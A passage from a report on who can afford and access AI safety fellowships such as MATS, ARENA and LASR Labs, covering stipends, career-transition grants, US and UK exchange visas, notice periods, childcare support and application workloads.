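Programs of this size could afford a stipend. Paying £500 a week to 30 people for five weeks would cost £75,000 a cohort. If ARENA paid only those who said they needed it, and ten did, it would cost £25,000. ARENA could ask who needs a stipend after making its offers, so nobody would worry that requesting one might hurt their chances. It would still have to mention the stipend in its advertisements, because people who can't afford five weeks without pay would otherwise not apply.

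### Grants to individuals

People can also ask a funder to pay them directly. BlueDot, a UK organisation that runs courses on AI safety, offers *Career Transition Grants* of between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. The average grant equals five months of the engineer's salary and is more than the $52,900 the engineer would lose by attending MATS and then spending three months looking for work.

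The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. Recipients send weekly updates and have regular calls with a BlueDot contact. If they get a full-time job before the grant runs out, they return the remaining money. The grant therefore works somewhat like insurance, because it lets people keep looking if their search is slow and costs BlueDot little if they find a job quickly.

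The conditions exclude some people the grants might otherwise help. BlueDot funds only full-time transitions and won't support someone who keeps even a part-time job, as a parent might want to do for security. It also looks for evidence that applicants have already started, such as research or writing. People with busy jobs have to produce that evidence in the evenings, although BlueDot will consider comparable achievements from other fields.

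BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The rule depends on where the money goes, so an Indian engineer living in London is probably eligible, but one living in Bangalore isn't. It excludes people in the world's two most populous countries, including many engineers who could make good use of $20,000.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accepts applicants from any country. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers study, unpaid internships and periods of career change. Applications are open with no closing date, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks. In May 2026, it announced that BlueDot would help evaluate applications for the next several weeks, though Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions. During that period, applying to both organizations probably gave a person less than two independent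 chances.

Coefficient Giving prefers to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere. Recipients have to report other income, including fellowships, which may change the grant. The engineer therefore can't count on a grant to make up the $15,400 shortfall at MATS. BlueDot is more flexible, because it asks what the money would change and doesn't require that the move be impossible without it. But someone who wanted to add a BlueDot grant to a fellowship would first need to ask whether the fellowship counts as a job.

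Grants have helped people leave ordinary jobs. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when Coefficient Giving funded her to quit and take a master's degree in machine learning. She now tests AI models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with two grants, the second of which supports his doctorate at Cambridge. He said that without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree.

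Coefficient Giving chose these examples to illustrate its program, so they don't show how often such moves succeed. Another recipient, Bryce Cai, thought his move would have taken several months longer without a grant, which suggests he would have made it anyway. Grants might matter more to people with less money, but neither funder reports results by recipients' income.

A grant also has to arrive in time. Suppose the engineer gets an offer from MATS on 15 November and applies to Coefficient Giving that day. A decision after six weeks would come on 27 December, leaving about three weeks to serve a notice period before the program starts on 19 January. A decision from BlueDot after two weeks would leave about seven weeks. Applying earlier would leave more time, but the engineer would be asking for money to attend a program that hadn't yet accepted them.

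## Who can move to Berkeley or London, and who is allowed to?

A fellow who can afford a program still needs the legal right to work or train in the country where it takes place. Citizens and permanent residents have that right, and so do some visa holders, for example through a spouse. Nearly everyone else who wants to come for a few months needs an exchange visa, either the J-1 in the United States or the Government Authorised Exchange visa in the UK. An approved organisation must sponsor the applicant for either visa, so an engineer in Nairobi who passes every interview can still go only if the program or one of its partners will sponsor them.

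### The two exchange visas

The table compares the rules in the US State Department's *Exchange Visitor Visa* with those in the UK government's *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)* and *Immigration Rules Appendix Temporary Work*.

| | US J-1 | UK exchange visa |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A program the State Department has approved | A licensed organisation running an approved scheme, a university or a government body |
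| Fees for the fellow | $405 | £319, plus a health surcharge, usually £1,035 a year |
| Usual wait | Varies with the local queue for interviews | 3 weeks from abroad |
| Earliest arrival | 30 days before the start | 14 days before the start |
| Partner's right to work | Only with a separate permit | Yes, in almost any job |

For a J-1 visa, the sponsor enters the fellow's details in SEVIS, a government database, and sends the fellow a certificate. The fellow then fills in an online application, pays the fees and usually attends an interview at a US embassy or consulate. The fees total $405, made up of a $185 application fee and a $220 database fee, according to the University of Minnesota's *Exchange Visitor Fees*. In July 2025 Congress added another fee of at least $250, but the government had not begun to collect it by the end of that month.

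People who can visit the United States without a visa, such as many Europeans, still need a J-1 to join an exchange program. Canadians don't need the visa, but they must show the certificate at the border.

The UK visa puts more conditions on the fellowship itself. The fellowship must pay at least the minimum wage, be additional to the host's normal staffing and be in a listed skilled occupation. LASR Labs pays about £29 an hour for a 40-hour week, well above the minimum wage. ARENA doesn't pay participants, so its bootcamp would probably not qualify. ARENA promises to cover the cost of a "travel visa" but doesn't say which type.

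Both visas can make it harder for fellows to stay for a job after the program. Someone on the UK visa needs a different visa to take a permanent job. Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get a US work visa or permanent residence. This applies if a government helped pay for their program, or if a US list names their field among the skills their home country needs. They can request a waiver.

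### US rules since 2025

Some people cannot get a J-1 because of their nationality. On 1 January 2026 the United States stopped issuing J visas to nationals of 38 countries, with narrow exceptions. The US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) lists the countries, which include Nigeria, Tanzania, Senegal, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Kenya and India are not on the list. Dual nationals can apply with a passport from an unlisted country. Other nationals of listed countries may still apply and attend an interview, but they would pay a non-refundable fee and almost certainly be refused. The restrictions were still in force on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

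Since September 2025, the US State Department has told nonimmigrant visa applicants to apply in their country of nationality or residence, which makes it harder to find a shorter queue abroad. Where the United States doesn't process these visas, it assigns another location. *Adjudicating Nonimmigrant Visa (NIV) Applicants in Their Country of Residence* lists Astana and Warsaw for Russians, so an engineer in Moscow would have to travel to Kazakhstan or Poland for the interview.

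Visa interviews can also stop without warning. In late May 2025 the US government told its embassies to stop scheduling new ones for students and exchange visitors. Scheduling resumed by 18 June, with a check of every applicant's social media. In mid-July some applicants in Toronto still couldn't find an appointment before February 2026 for programs starting in autumn 2025, according to the *Knowledge Hub Executive Actions Impacts Host and Participant FAQ* from Cultural Vistas, a nonprofit that sponsors J-1 visas for interns and trainees at other organisations.

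At present, a sponsor can extend a fellow's stay by issuing a new certificate. A rule due to take effect in September 2026 would also have required approval from the immigration service. A MATS fellow with a 12-week certificate would have needed to make this second application, with its own fees, before starting a funded extension of 6 or 12 months. A federal judge struck down the rule on 16 November, according to the National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). The government's appeal against his earlier order blocking the rule is still pending.

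### Which programs sponsor fellows

MATS provides J-1 visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London. It also tells people who have trouble getting a US visa that it can probably support them from its London office. These statements are consistent only if the London option is for people who already have the right to be in the UK, such as an Indian engineer with permanent residence there. If the J-1 falls through for an engineer in Hyderabad without that right, they can only ask to take part remotely, which depends mostly on the mentor. MATS doesn't spell this out, so applicants could easily count on a fallback they don't have.

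MATS allows a few fellows to work 20 hours a week, but not in Berkeley on a J-1. Anyone who needs a J-1 would have to work that schedule remotely or from the UK, where MATS won't help with a visa.

LASR Labs offers visa support under the UK exchange scheme to anyone without the right to work there. LawAI, a think tank that runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, uses a partner organisation as the sponsor under this scheme, and the partner considers each case. LawAI pays the application fee and health surcharge, and tries to arrange remote work if the government refuses the visa. A small program can therefore host fellows who need visas without its own sponsor licence if it finds a partner that has one.

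Anthropic requires fellows to have full-time work authorization in the United States, the UK or Canada and to be in that country during the program. It does sponsor visas for permanent staff and employs an immigration lawyer. The cost of paperwork probably doesn't explain the difference, since the University of Minnesota charges its departments $560 to prepare a J-1 scholar's documents, about a seventh of one week's stipend at Anthropic. A better explanation may be that Anthropic hires many of its fellows, while exchange visas are meant for temporary stays. People who don't meet these requirements have to apply for jobs at Anthropic without first showing what they can do as fellows.

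Some offers of help are vaguer. According to an AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, Constellation's visiting fellowship, which is separate from Astra, offers "guidance" to international fellows. That could mean anything from a sponsor to a list of links, so an applicant would need to ask.

The next table applies these rules to four engineers, each equally able to do the work.

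| Engineer | MATS, Berkeley | MATS, London | LASR Labs | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, in Lagos | No | No | With exchange visa | No |
| Indian, in Hyderabad | With J-1 | No | With exchange visa | No |
| Canadian, in Toronto | With J-1 certificate | No | With exchange visa | Yes, from Canada |
| Indian, permanent resident in London | With J-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the Nigerian engineer has no second passport and that none of the four has work rights beyond those shown. The engineer in Lagos can attend only one of the four options, while the engineer in London, who may have the same degree and experience as the one in Hyderabad, can attend all four.

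### From an offer in November to a January start

Suppose the engineer in Hyderabad receives offers from MATS and LASR Labs on 15 November. Both programs start in January, so the engineer has eight or nine weeks to get a visa.

Much depends on how long applicants wait for a visa interview. *Wait times for US visa appointments drop, shortest for New Delhi*, an undated Gujarat Samachar report of State Department figures, puts the wait for student and exchange visas at half a month in New Delhi, two months in Chennai, two and a half in Hyderabad and three in Mumbai. On these figures, an applicant elsewhere in India could get an earlier interview by travelling to New Delhi.

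The table below uses guesses for three intervals: two weeks for each sponsor to prepare its documents, a week to arrange the UK identity check, and a week for the US consulate to return the passport after the interview. The other intervals come from the New Delhi queue and the UK's usual decision time.

| Step | MATS, Berkeley | LASR Labs, London |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 15 November | 15 November |
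| Sponsor's documents arrive | 29 November | 29 November |
| US interview or UK identity check | 14 December | 6 December |
| Visa arrives | 21 December | 27 December |
| Program starts | 19 January | 11 January |
| Time to spare | 29 days | 15 days |

The engineer can reach either program on time, but the US plan depends on getting that appointment in New Delhi. With Chennai's two-month queue, the interview would fall on 28 January, nine days after MATS starts. After the interview, the consular officer can order further checks, for which the State Department gives no fixed limit. If these took six weeks, they would also end after the program had begun.

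MATS sometimes lets fellows arrive late and might do so for a delayed visa. But it reduces the stipend in proportion, so the engineer would lose $1,600 for each missed week. A latecomer at LASR Labs would miss the week when fellows choose their projects.

The engineer may have to resign from their job at home before they have a visa. The State Department warns people not to buy tickets or make final travel plans until they have the visa. If the engineer's contract requires 30 days' notice, they have to resign by about 18 December, three days before the passport comes back, to finish work and fly to Berkeley in time. With 60 days' notice, they have to resign almost as soon as the offer arrives, before the sponsor has sent anything. The engineer can ask their employer to shorten the notice period or grant unpaid leave. Without either, they have to give up a salary for a place they could still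 lose if a consular officer refuses the visa, a risk that an American fellow resigning on the same day doesn't face.

The UK timetable is more predictable but leaves less room for delay. If the sponsor took more than four weeks to issue its certificate, the engineer would miss the start of the program. People from some countries need a tuberculosis test, and people who will research certain sensitive subjects need a security clearance certificate before they apply. Applicants must also show that they have held at least £1,270 for 28 days. If the engineer borrowed the money on the day of the offer, they could not apply until 13 December. With a week to arrange the identity check and three weeks for the decision, the visa would arrive on 10 January, one day before the program starts. A sponsor with the top official rating can remove the savings requirement by promising to cover the fellow's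 first month if necessary.

A Kenyan engineer would follow the same steps but would have more trouble paying the US database fee. Citizens of Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Cameroon and Gambia, and people born there, can't pay it by credit card, according to the University at Buffalo's *SEVIS I-901 Fee*, though the rule may have changed since that page was written. They must use a money order, a Western Union service or a certified cheque from an American bank. The engineer has to pay before the visa interview, and the fee isn't refunded if the visa is refused.

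Even if MATS sponsored visas for London, a fellow refused a US visa might not get there in time. A refusal in New Delhi on 14 December would leave 36 days before the program started, and the UK process takes 42 days in the table. MATS would have to prepare the UK documents while the US application was pending, pay for a faster decision where one was available, or let the fellow arrive about a week late.

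Earlier offers would help in both countries. UK rules allow people to apply for a visa up to three months before they start, so LASR Labs could gain more than a month by making offers in mid-October to people who need visas. LawAI leaves even less time, aiming to decide by mid-December for a 1 February start. But its form lets applicants say they need a decision by a certain date, and those who need visas could use this to ask for more time.

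### When a partner or children come too

The UK is easier for a fellow's partner, who can be employed or self-employed there without a separate permit, in anything except professional sport. In the United States, a fellow's spouse and unmarried children under 21 can apply for J-2 visas if the fellow's type of exchange program allows it. Children can go to school, but the spouse has to apply for a work permit, which could take much of a 12-week program to arrive.

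Each family member also needs their own permission to enter. A Kenyan engineer married to a Tanzanian could get a J-1, but the suspension would stop their spouse from getting a J-2 unless the spouse held another passport. Since January 2026, according to Cultural Vistas, the US immigration service has put on hold work permit applications from people born in the affected countries. A spouse who was born in Tanzania but is now a Kenyan citizen might therefore be able to come but not to work.

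A fellow who brings a spouse and one child to Berkeley pays $775 in government fees, because only the fellow pays the database fee. The same family pays £957 in application fees for London, plus any health surcharge, and has to show £1,870 in savings unless the sponsor vouches for them. LASR Labs and MATS promise flights for fellows, but neither mentions flights for families.

A partner with the right to work may still not find a job, because few employers will hire someone for 13 weeks. The right is most useful to partners who can keep a remote job or work for themselves. A nurse or a schoolteacher would probably have to take unpaid leave, and the household would lose a second income. Many couples will decide that one of them should go alone, which is easier if they don't have to arrange childcare for those months.

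### Leases, health care and safety

Moving temporarily is awkward even for people who don't need a visa. Landlords often prefer tenants who stay at least six months, and a person with a lease at home may not be allowed to sublet. MATS and ARENA avoid the first problem by providing housing. A LASR Labs fellow on an exchange visa can enter the UK no more than 14 days before the program starts, so they must either find a room in London in that time or rent one they haven't seen.

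The UK's immigration health surcharge pays for access to the National Health Service. In the United States, J-1 visitors must have medical insurance, so a fellow needs to know who buys it and what it excludes. These details may never matter to a healthy 25-year-old, but someone with diabetes or in the middle of cancer treatment has to find a doctor and a supply of medicine in a new country, perhaps within a month of learning that they can go.

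Some people could get a US visa but may not want to apply for one. Consular officers now check J-1 applicants' social media for hostility towards the United States, including its government and culture, among other things. Cultural Vistas advises its visitors to expect longer questioning at the border and possible searches of their phones and laptops, to carry an emergency number, and to know their rights. Somebody who writes critically about American AI policy could reasonably see this as a risk, although nobody has measured how many people it deters.

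### Offers that visas have cost

None of the programs seems to publish how many fellows it loses to visa problems. The number is hard to estimate from MATS's summer 2026 figures. Some of the 18 or so people who turned down places may have expected visa trouble, but anyone who accepted and then failed to get a visa would still count among the 108 acceptances.

People from other countries do get places at MATS and ARENA, but neither program seems to publish how many of them needed a visa.

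Every fellow who comes to MATS on a J-1 needs a certificate, so MATS probably already has the records to count the certificates and see how many of those people arrived. That count would miss anyone who saw the rules and never applied. MATS could estimate the size of that group using the US suspension, which began on a known date and affected some countries but not their neighbours. It could compare applications from Nigeria and Tanzania before and after the suspension with those from Ghana and Kenya over the same period. If the first pair fell and the second didn't, the suspension would be the most likely reason, though the numbers from any one country may be too small to tell.

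## Can people with jobs, children or other dependants take a full-time place?

A full-time program takes up hours that many people already spend working or caring for dependants. People with jobs have to resign or arrange leave, and people who look after a child or an ill parent have to find someone else to do it or bring the family along.

### Leaving a job in time

How quickly someone can leave a job depends mostly on their contract. In the United States most employees can legally leave at once, and two weeks' notice is the custom. British contracts commonly set a notice period of one month, and often three for senior staff. Many Indian software companies ask for 60 or 90 days. University lecturers often have to wait for the end of a term.

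The table shows who could serve out their notice if they resigned on the day the offer arrived.

| Program | Offer | Start | Time between | One month's notice | Two months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 | 21 Jul 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 6 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | By 25 Jul 2026 | 14 Sep 2026 | About 7 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| LASR Labs | Nov 2026 | 11 Jan 2027 | 6–10 weeks | Yes | Only with an offer by about 10 Nov | No |
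| MATS | Early to mid-Nov 2026 | 19 Jan 2027 | 9–11 weeks | Yes | Just | No |

An engineer with two months' notice who hears from MATS on 15 November would have to resign the same day to finish work on 15 January, four days before the program starts. With three months' notice, the engineer would finish on 15 February and miss nearly four of the 12 weeks. Some employers let staff leave early, and unused holiday can shorten the wait, but an applicant can't count on either. The time programs leave between offer and start therefore suits junior staff and Americans better than senior staff in Britain or India.

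MATS takes about ten weeks to choose its fellows, from the 6 September deadline to mid-November. It could help people with long notice periods by opening applications a month earlier, though applicants and mentors would then have to commit to dates further ahead. For its early 2026 residency, PIBBSS considered applications as they arrived and offered early decisions to people who applied well before the 2 November deadline, so an academic who applied early could get more notice than the nine weeks between the deadline and the start.

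Programs can also let people defer, as ARENA did for three people in 2025. MATS doesn't mention deferral in its *Frequently asked questions*, but it began running three cohorts a year in 2026, so a fellow who deferred would wait only about four months.

### Taking leave instead

Unpaid leave is safer than resigning because the employee keeps the job. British and American law protect leave for purposes such as illness or a new baby, but give employees no general right to time off to try another career. So the engineer would need the employer's agreement, which is easier to get for five weeks at ARENA than for five months at Astra. Someone who already knows the basics of neural networks can cut ARENA to four weeks by skipping the optional first week, as four of the 27 participants did in September 2025.

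Applicants with jobs can find it hard to decide when to ask for leave. An engineer who asks before applying reveals that they may want to leave the job, and most who do so won't get a place, since MATS accepts about one applicant in 20. Waiting for an offer in mid-November gives the employer nine weeks, including Christmas, to agree and find cover.

Someone on unpaid leave is still an employee, so any limits on outside work in their contract still apply. Many contracts require permission for other paid work, and some give the employer rights over software or inventions the employee produces in the same line of business. MATS's mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and an employer that sells AI products might regard three months with one of them as work for a competitor. The research is usually meant for publication, so the fellow would want written agreement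 that the employer won't claim it.

Resigning removes the ban on outside work, but the engineer then has no job to return to and could face the three-month search described earlier, which would cost more than the program. People can rarely settle these questions in the few days they have to accept an offer. Programs could help by giving applicants a short letter for employers that describes the work, the dates and who will own the results.

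### What programs tell parents

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* covers tax, visas, housing and student cards, but mentions family only as a reason to take part remotely. It doesn't mention children, partners, family housing or childcare, and LASR Labs doesn't discuss them in its announcement for the January 2027 cohort either.

ARENA housed participants of its September 2025 bootcamp in Airbnb properties about half an hour from the office. It planned to switch to corporate-style accommodation about 20 minutes away, citing unreliable landlords and unequal commutes, but didn't say whether a partner or child could stay there. Free housing is worth a lot to a single person, but a parent needs to know whether it means a room in a shared flat.

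Program dates matter to parents of school-age children. MATS's winter cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April, so a parent who brings a child to Berkeley has to find a school that will take the child for 12 weeks. The summer cohort, from June to August, falls largely in the American school holidays, so a child from the United States would miss little school but would need childcare all day. A child from England could also miss about seven weeks of term, because most schools there don't break up until late July.

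Even parents who live near the office may miss part of the program. The shared office in Shoreditch hosts evening talks as well as lunchtime events, and ARENA participants rated being there 9.7 out of 10, higher than almost anything else. A parent who has to collect a child from nursery at six can attend for the full working day but will miss the evening, when people may be more likely to meet future colleagues.

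Academics have the same trouble at conferences. In *A qualitative study exploring experiences and challenges of combining clinical academic training with family life*, a clinical lecturer describes poster sessions that ended at 9.30pm, after the conference childcare had closed. She wonders how she could present her work and meet people if she had to bring her child along at bedtime.

### Research on carers and short stays abroad

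We found no study of carers in AI safety programs, but researchers have studied fellowships of a similar length in other fields. For *An intersectional gender analysis of familial and socio-cultural drivers of inequitable scientific career progression*, Liani, Nyamongo and colleagues (2021) interviewed 58 African health researchers, 32 women and 26 men, from 13 countries. All of them belonged to a training initiative that offered travel grants for conferences and for visits to research partners in Europe and other richer regions. The visits usually lasted three to six months, about as long as MATS and its shortest extension. Half of the women and 11 of the men had a child under five.

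Some mothers of young children chose short trips over long ones. Many had paid help at home while they worked but feared that a helper might mistreat their children while they were abroad. Some said that in-laws would criticise them for going even if the program paid for childcare. Researchers married to other researchers took turns to travel. One woman in such a couple was thinking of leaving research because her doctorate slowed whenever her husband was away.

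Some married men also turned down long visits. One feared that relatives would accuse him of abandoning his marriage. Another had become head of his extended family when his father died, and the family postponed weddings and funerals when he was away. Program organizers who consider only parents with small children would overlook people like him, and the unmarried woman in the study who struggled to find time to write while caring for elderly relatives.

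The interviews explain why people turn down funded places, but Liani and colleagues don't report how many visits the initiative offered or how many people refused. Everyone they interviewed had already joined the initiative, so the study leaves out carers who never applied. Family expectations also differ between Kampala and California, though the practical difficulty of leaving a two-year-old for three months is much the same. In *Gender disparity in publication records*, a study of women researchers in computing and engineering, one interviewee said that even two or three days away might be too long for a mother.

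### Allowances for families and childcare

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships pay for scientists to work abroad, usually for a year or more, and give those with families extra money. UKRO (2023), an office that advises British universities on EU funding, lists a family allowance of €660 a month on top of €5,990 for living costs and €710 for moving. A slide presentation from REA, the EU agency that manages the fellowships, gives a higher living allowance of €6,350 but the same family allowance.

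At that rate, a fellow on a 12-week program would get about €1,800. The EU pays the same flat rate whatever a family's costs, so the sum is easy to budget for, but it may cover most of one family's extra costs and very little of another's.

Research trainees on Kirschstein awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can claim up to $3,000 a year for childcare. Colorado State University's *Guidance on Childcare costs on NIH-NRSA* (2026) explains that the limit applies to each trainee, however many children they have. The children must live with the trainee and be under 13, or under 18 if disabled, and the carer must be licensed and unrelated to the trainee.

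NIH's childcare rules would fit an AI safety fellowship badly. A fellow whose mother flies in to look after the baby couldn't claim for her help. A father who leaves his children at home with his partner might not count as living with them. According to the University of Iowa's *NIH NRSA Childcare Costs*, NIH also won't pay costs retroactively and excludes short-term trainees, who have the least time to arrange care.

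From 2022, NIH gave universities the full childcare allowance for every full-time training place, and universities reported what they hadn't spent. *Updated Procedures for Childcare Costs for Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service* (2025) announced that NIH would pay up front for only 25% of places, and that universities with more eligible parents could ask for more. NIH doesn't give the rate of use, but the change suggests that fewer than a quarter of trainees usually claimed. Perhaps few had young children, or many relied on relatives and unlicensed carers. NIH hasn't tested what the money achieves, and the search for this report found no evaluation of whether either allowance leads more parents to apply.

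The NIH's new method would still be a cheap way for a program to start helping with childcare. If MATS budgeted $3,000 per person for a quarter of a 108-person cohort, it would set aside $81,000, less than a fifth of the cost of its latest stipend rise. But if childcare in Berkeley cost $500 a week per child, $3,000 would cover half of a 12-week bill for one child and a quarter of the bill for two.

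An allowance also doesn't help parents who can't find a nursery place. The clinical lecturer's university offered to pay either for extra childcare or for someone to travel with her. She couldn't use either, because her child's nursery was often full and her husband didn't have enough annual leave to come. A fellow who arrives in Berkeley in January and needs a nursery place for 12 weeks would probably find it at least as hard to get one, so a list of nurseries and childminders that accept short stays could help as much as the allowance.

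### How case-by-case exceptions work

MATS may depart from its standard terms and agree to a 20-hour week (though not in Berkeley on a J-1 visa), different dates or remote work.

A 20-hour week could let a fellow keep a part-time job or share childcare with a partner. MATS pays in proportion to hours, so the fellow would get $800 a week, or $9,600 over 12 weeks. It still expects fellows on reduced hours to attend core activities and most organised events. If meetings and events take five hours a week, a full-time fellow has 35 hours left for research and a half-time fellow has 15. The half-time fellow would therefore get half the stipend but less than half the research time, and would need a smaller project.

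MATS describes its conditions for remote work differently in two places. The announcement for its January 2027 cohort says that it is open to remote participation "for exceptional candidates on a case-by-case basis". Its *Frequently asked questions* says that the decision depends mainly on the mentor and that many mentors are open to the idea, especially when family or other obligations make it hard to attend. A mother who read only the announcement would think that she had to be exceptional, and would not learn that her family obligations are a good reason to ask.

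MATS's matching process adds another difficulty. Applicants rank the research groups they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS then sends each successful applicant a single offer. A father who can only work remotely might match with his first choice and then learn that this mentor wants everyone in the office. If he had known which mentors were flexible, he could have ranked one of them first.

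The PIBBSS residency in London also offered a remote option to exceptional applicants, so that they could keep existing academic posts. The residency ran from 5 January to 13 February, which overlaps with the start of teaching at many universities, so lecturers would have been hard to recruit without the remote option. PIBBSS named academic posts because the residency was aimed mainly at academics, but a researcher who worked in industry or had a sick parent could reasonably have concluded that the option wasn't for them.

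The EU fellowships handle this more formally. Fellows normally work full-time but can work part-time for professional reasons if REA agrees beforehand. REA also decides case by case, but fellows know which reasons count and whom to ask, and they don't have to be exceptional.

### Who asks for an exception

One objection to discretionary exceptions is that they go to people confident enough to ask. A new graduate whose parents are professors may assume the rules are flexible, while an equally good applicant who has never dealt with an American nonprofit may take the full-time requirement literally. Nobody has tested this in AI safety programs, but economists have studied similar requests.

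Leibbrandt and List (2015), in *Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?*, randomly assigned nearly 2,500 job seekers to jobs with different contract terms. Some learned that the pay was negotiable, and others saw nothing about negotiation. When the terms didn't mention negotiation, men were more likely to ask for more money, and women were more likely to signal that they would accept less. When the terms said pay was negotiable, this difference disappeared and even tended to reverse. Men also preferred jobs with vague rules about pay, so vagueness affected who applied as well as who negotiated.

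The experiment supports telling all applicants what they can ask for. MATS mostly does this already, since its exceptions are in writing. LASR Labs is closer to the version of the experiment that left this unsaid, because its announcement describes the program as full-time and in person and mentions no exceptions. If it does make exceptions, they probably go to people who ask anyway.

But the experiment was about pay and compared men with women, so it can't show how parents compare with people without children, or employees with students. Participants also didn't have to decide whether they were good enough to negotiate. MATS reserves shorter hours for "exceptionally strong" candidates, so applicants have to judge their own strength before asking, and those who underrate themselves probably won't ask even though they have read the rule.

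Applicants may also see more risk in asking MATS for flexibility than in asking an employer for higher pay, since someone negotiating pay usually has an offer, or at least the employer's interest. MATS tells people to give their availability during the application, when a parent may fear that the answer will count against them. Mentors who permit remote work have to learn of the request at some point, but MATS could wait to ask about hours until mentors have ranked the applicants.

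People who ask seem to get more. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, used records from a large American public university and found that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor raise their grade. Their surveys showed that men asked more often. Grades matter less than fellowships, but instructors, like mentors, decide case by case and mostly hear from people who come forward.

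A formal process can close the gap between women and men in asking for more time. Whillans, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Extension request avoidance predicts greater time stress among women*, ran nine studies of how people ask for more time to finish work. In one, students could request extensions through a formal process, and 24% of women and 25% of men did so at least once in a semester. *Institutional-level drivers of gender-inequitable scientific career progression in sub-Saharan Africa* describes research institutions with no formal policy on flexible hours. Staff there said senior researchers got flexible hours more easily, and one woman said a woman in a junior post wouldn't be comfortable asking her supervisor repeatedly. Most fellows are also junior to their mentors.

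Publishing a right to flexible work doesn't mean everyone will use it, though. In June 2014 the British government extended the right to request flexible work from parents and carers to all employees with 26 weeks' service. Xue, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Does the ‘right to request’ flexible work policy influence men’s and women’s uptake ...*, followed about 15,400 employees and compared people who gained the right with parents and carers who already had it. Among women, the share on reduced hours rose more in the group that gained the right, by about 3 percentage points at first, then 5 and finally 10. The share didn't rise among men or among women in routine jobs.

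Some of the later growth could have come from women who had no children in 2014, had them by 2020 and cut their hours for that reason, regardless of the law. The result for men matters more here, because men make up most MATS applicants. If fathers are reluctant to ask even when the law entitles them to, a line on a program's website may not persuade them to ask either.

Employers can also refuse requests. Xue and colleagues cite a survey of more than 44,000 women in the British public sector, in which 30% reported a refusal, and a 2021 survey in which half of mothers said their requests were refused or only partly accepted.

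### Why programs don't promise exceptions

Programs have good reasons to keep discretion over remote and part-time places. A MATS fellow depends on one mentor's time, and a mentor with a demanding job may be unwilling to supervise someone remotely. If MATS promised remote places to every parent, it would have to overrule unwilling mentors or break the promise. A LASR Labs fellow who worked half the hours would leave more work for the rest of a small team, who wouldn't have agreed to it.

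Too many exceptions would also leave the other fellows with fewer colleagues around them each day. A few remote fellows in a cohort of 108 would make little difference, but 40 would make a noticeable one. An organiser who can't tell how many people will ask for an exception has reason to decide each case separately.

A program could still explain how it decides. Before applications open, MATS could ask mentors whether they would take a remote or half-time fellow who has a job or a family to look after, and label each research group with the answer. Mentors would be free to refuse. Parents might have fewer mentors to choose from, but they would know which ones were possible before applying.

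## How long does applying take, and whom does that put off?

People have to find time to apply before they arrange leave, a visa or childcare. Most programs select in several stages, so applicants rarely know at the start how many hours applying will take.

### ARENA's form, test and interview

ARENA expects its application form to take no more than 90 minutes. The next step is a coding test of short programming puzzles, followed by an online interview. For ARENA 6.0, ARENA accepted forms for about two weeks in June 2025, ran the coding test over ten days and held interviews over another ten. Decisions came a little over six weeks after applications opened.

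The 90 minutes is advice, not a limit. One applicant to ARENA 7.0 wrote in a comment under ARENA's announcement that the last question took 160 minutes and all the others together took 10. For the last question, the applicant read a research paper, tried to run a follow-up experiment, wrote down some thoughts and cut them to fit the word limit. They had set aside three hours and still weren't happy with the answer.

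This is a single account, and the applicant may have been unusually thorough. But applicants can spend as long as they are willing to on an open-ended question, so those who stop at 90 minutes compete with others who spend longer.

### MATS's general stage and its streams

The MATS application is longer and varies more from person to person. MATS advises people to set aside "a few hours" for the general application, and more if they apply to several tracks (broad research areas). Applicants write two answers of 200 to 600 words each, take a 20-minute reasoning test, name two referees and, for some tracks, answer up to three more questions.

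People who pass in the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, then take one or two assessments of their coding and judgement about research. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who pass choose streams, which are research groups led by one or more mentors, and answer each stream's questions. Applicants in other tracks go straight to choosing streams. Mentors often add interviews and work tests of varying length.

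*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account of the autumn 2026 round, describes two tests of about an hour and a half each. MATS gave applicants around a week to complete that stage.

MATS lets people apply to any number of streams. Some apply to one or two and others to 20 or more, according to MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* If each stream's questions take half an hour, two streams take an hour and 20 take ten hours. MATS points out that strong applicants may apply more widely because more streams suit them, so simply comparing them with people who apply to fewer can't show whether applying widely helps. If it does, people with more free time have an advantage.

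MATS also bans applicants from using language models to write any part of the application, unless a particular form or test permits it, and may disqualify people who break the rule. The ban makes it more likely that mentors read the applicant's own thinking. It probably adds the most time for people who write English slowly, since the two long answers alone can total 1,200 words.

### A task of 12 to 20 hours

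Among the MATS streams that have published hours for their application tasks, Neel Nanda's seems to have the longest task. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, and selects fellows through a separate process. In 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. He encouraged them to use language models, as researchers do. His stream is also open for January 2027, but the MATS page *Neel Nanda* doesn't give a length for the current task.

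Applicants who do well on the task then face a second round of selection. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes a five-week online phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom would go on to the 12 weeks in person. In the 2025 round, the first three weeks of the online phase were part-time and the last two were full-time. MATS paid people for all five weeks, but someone with a job would have needed two weeks off for roughly a one-in-four chance of an in-person place.

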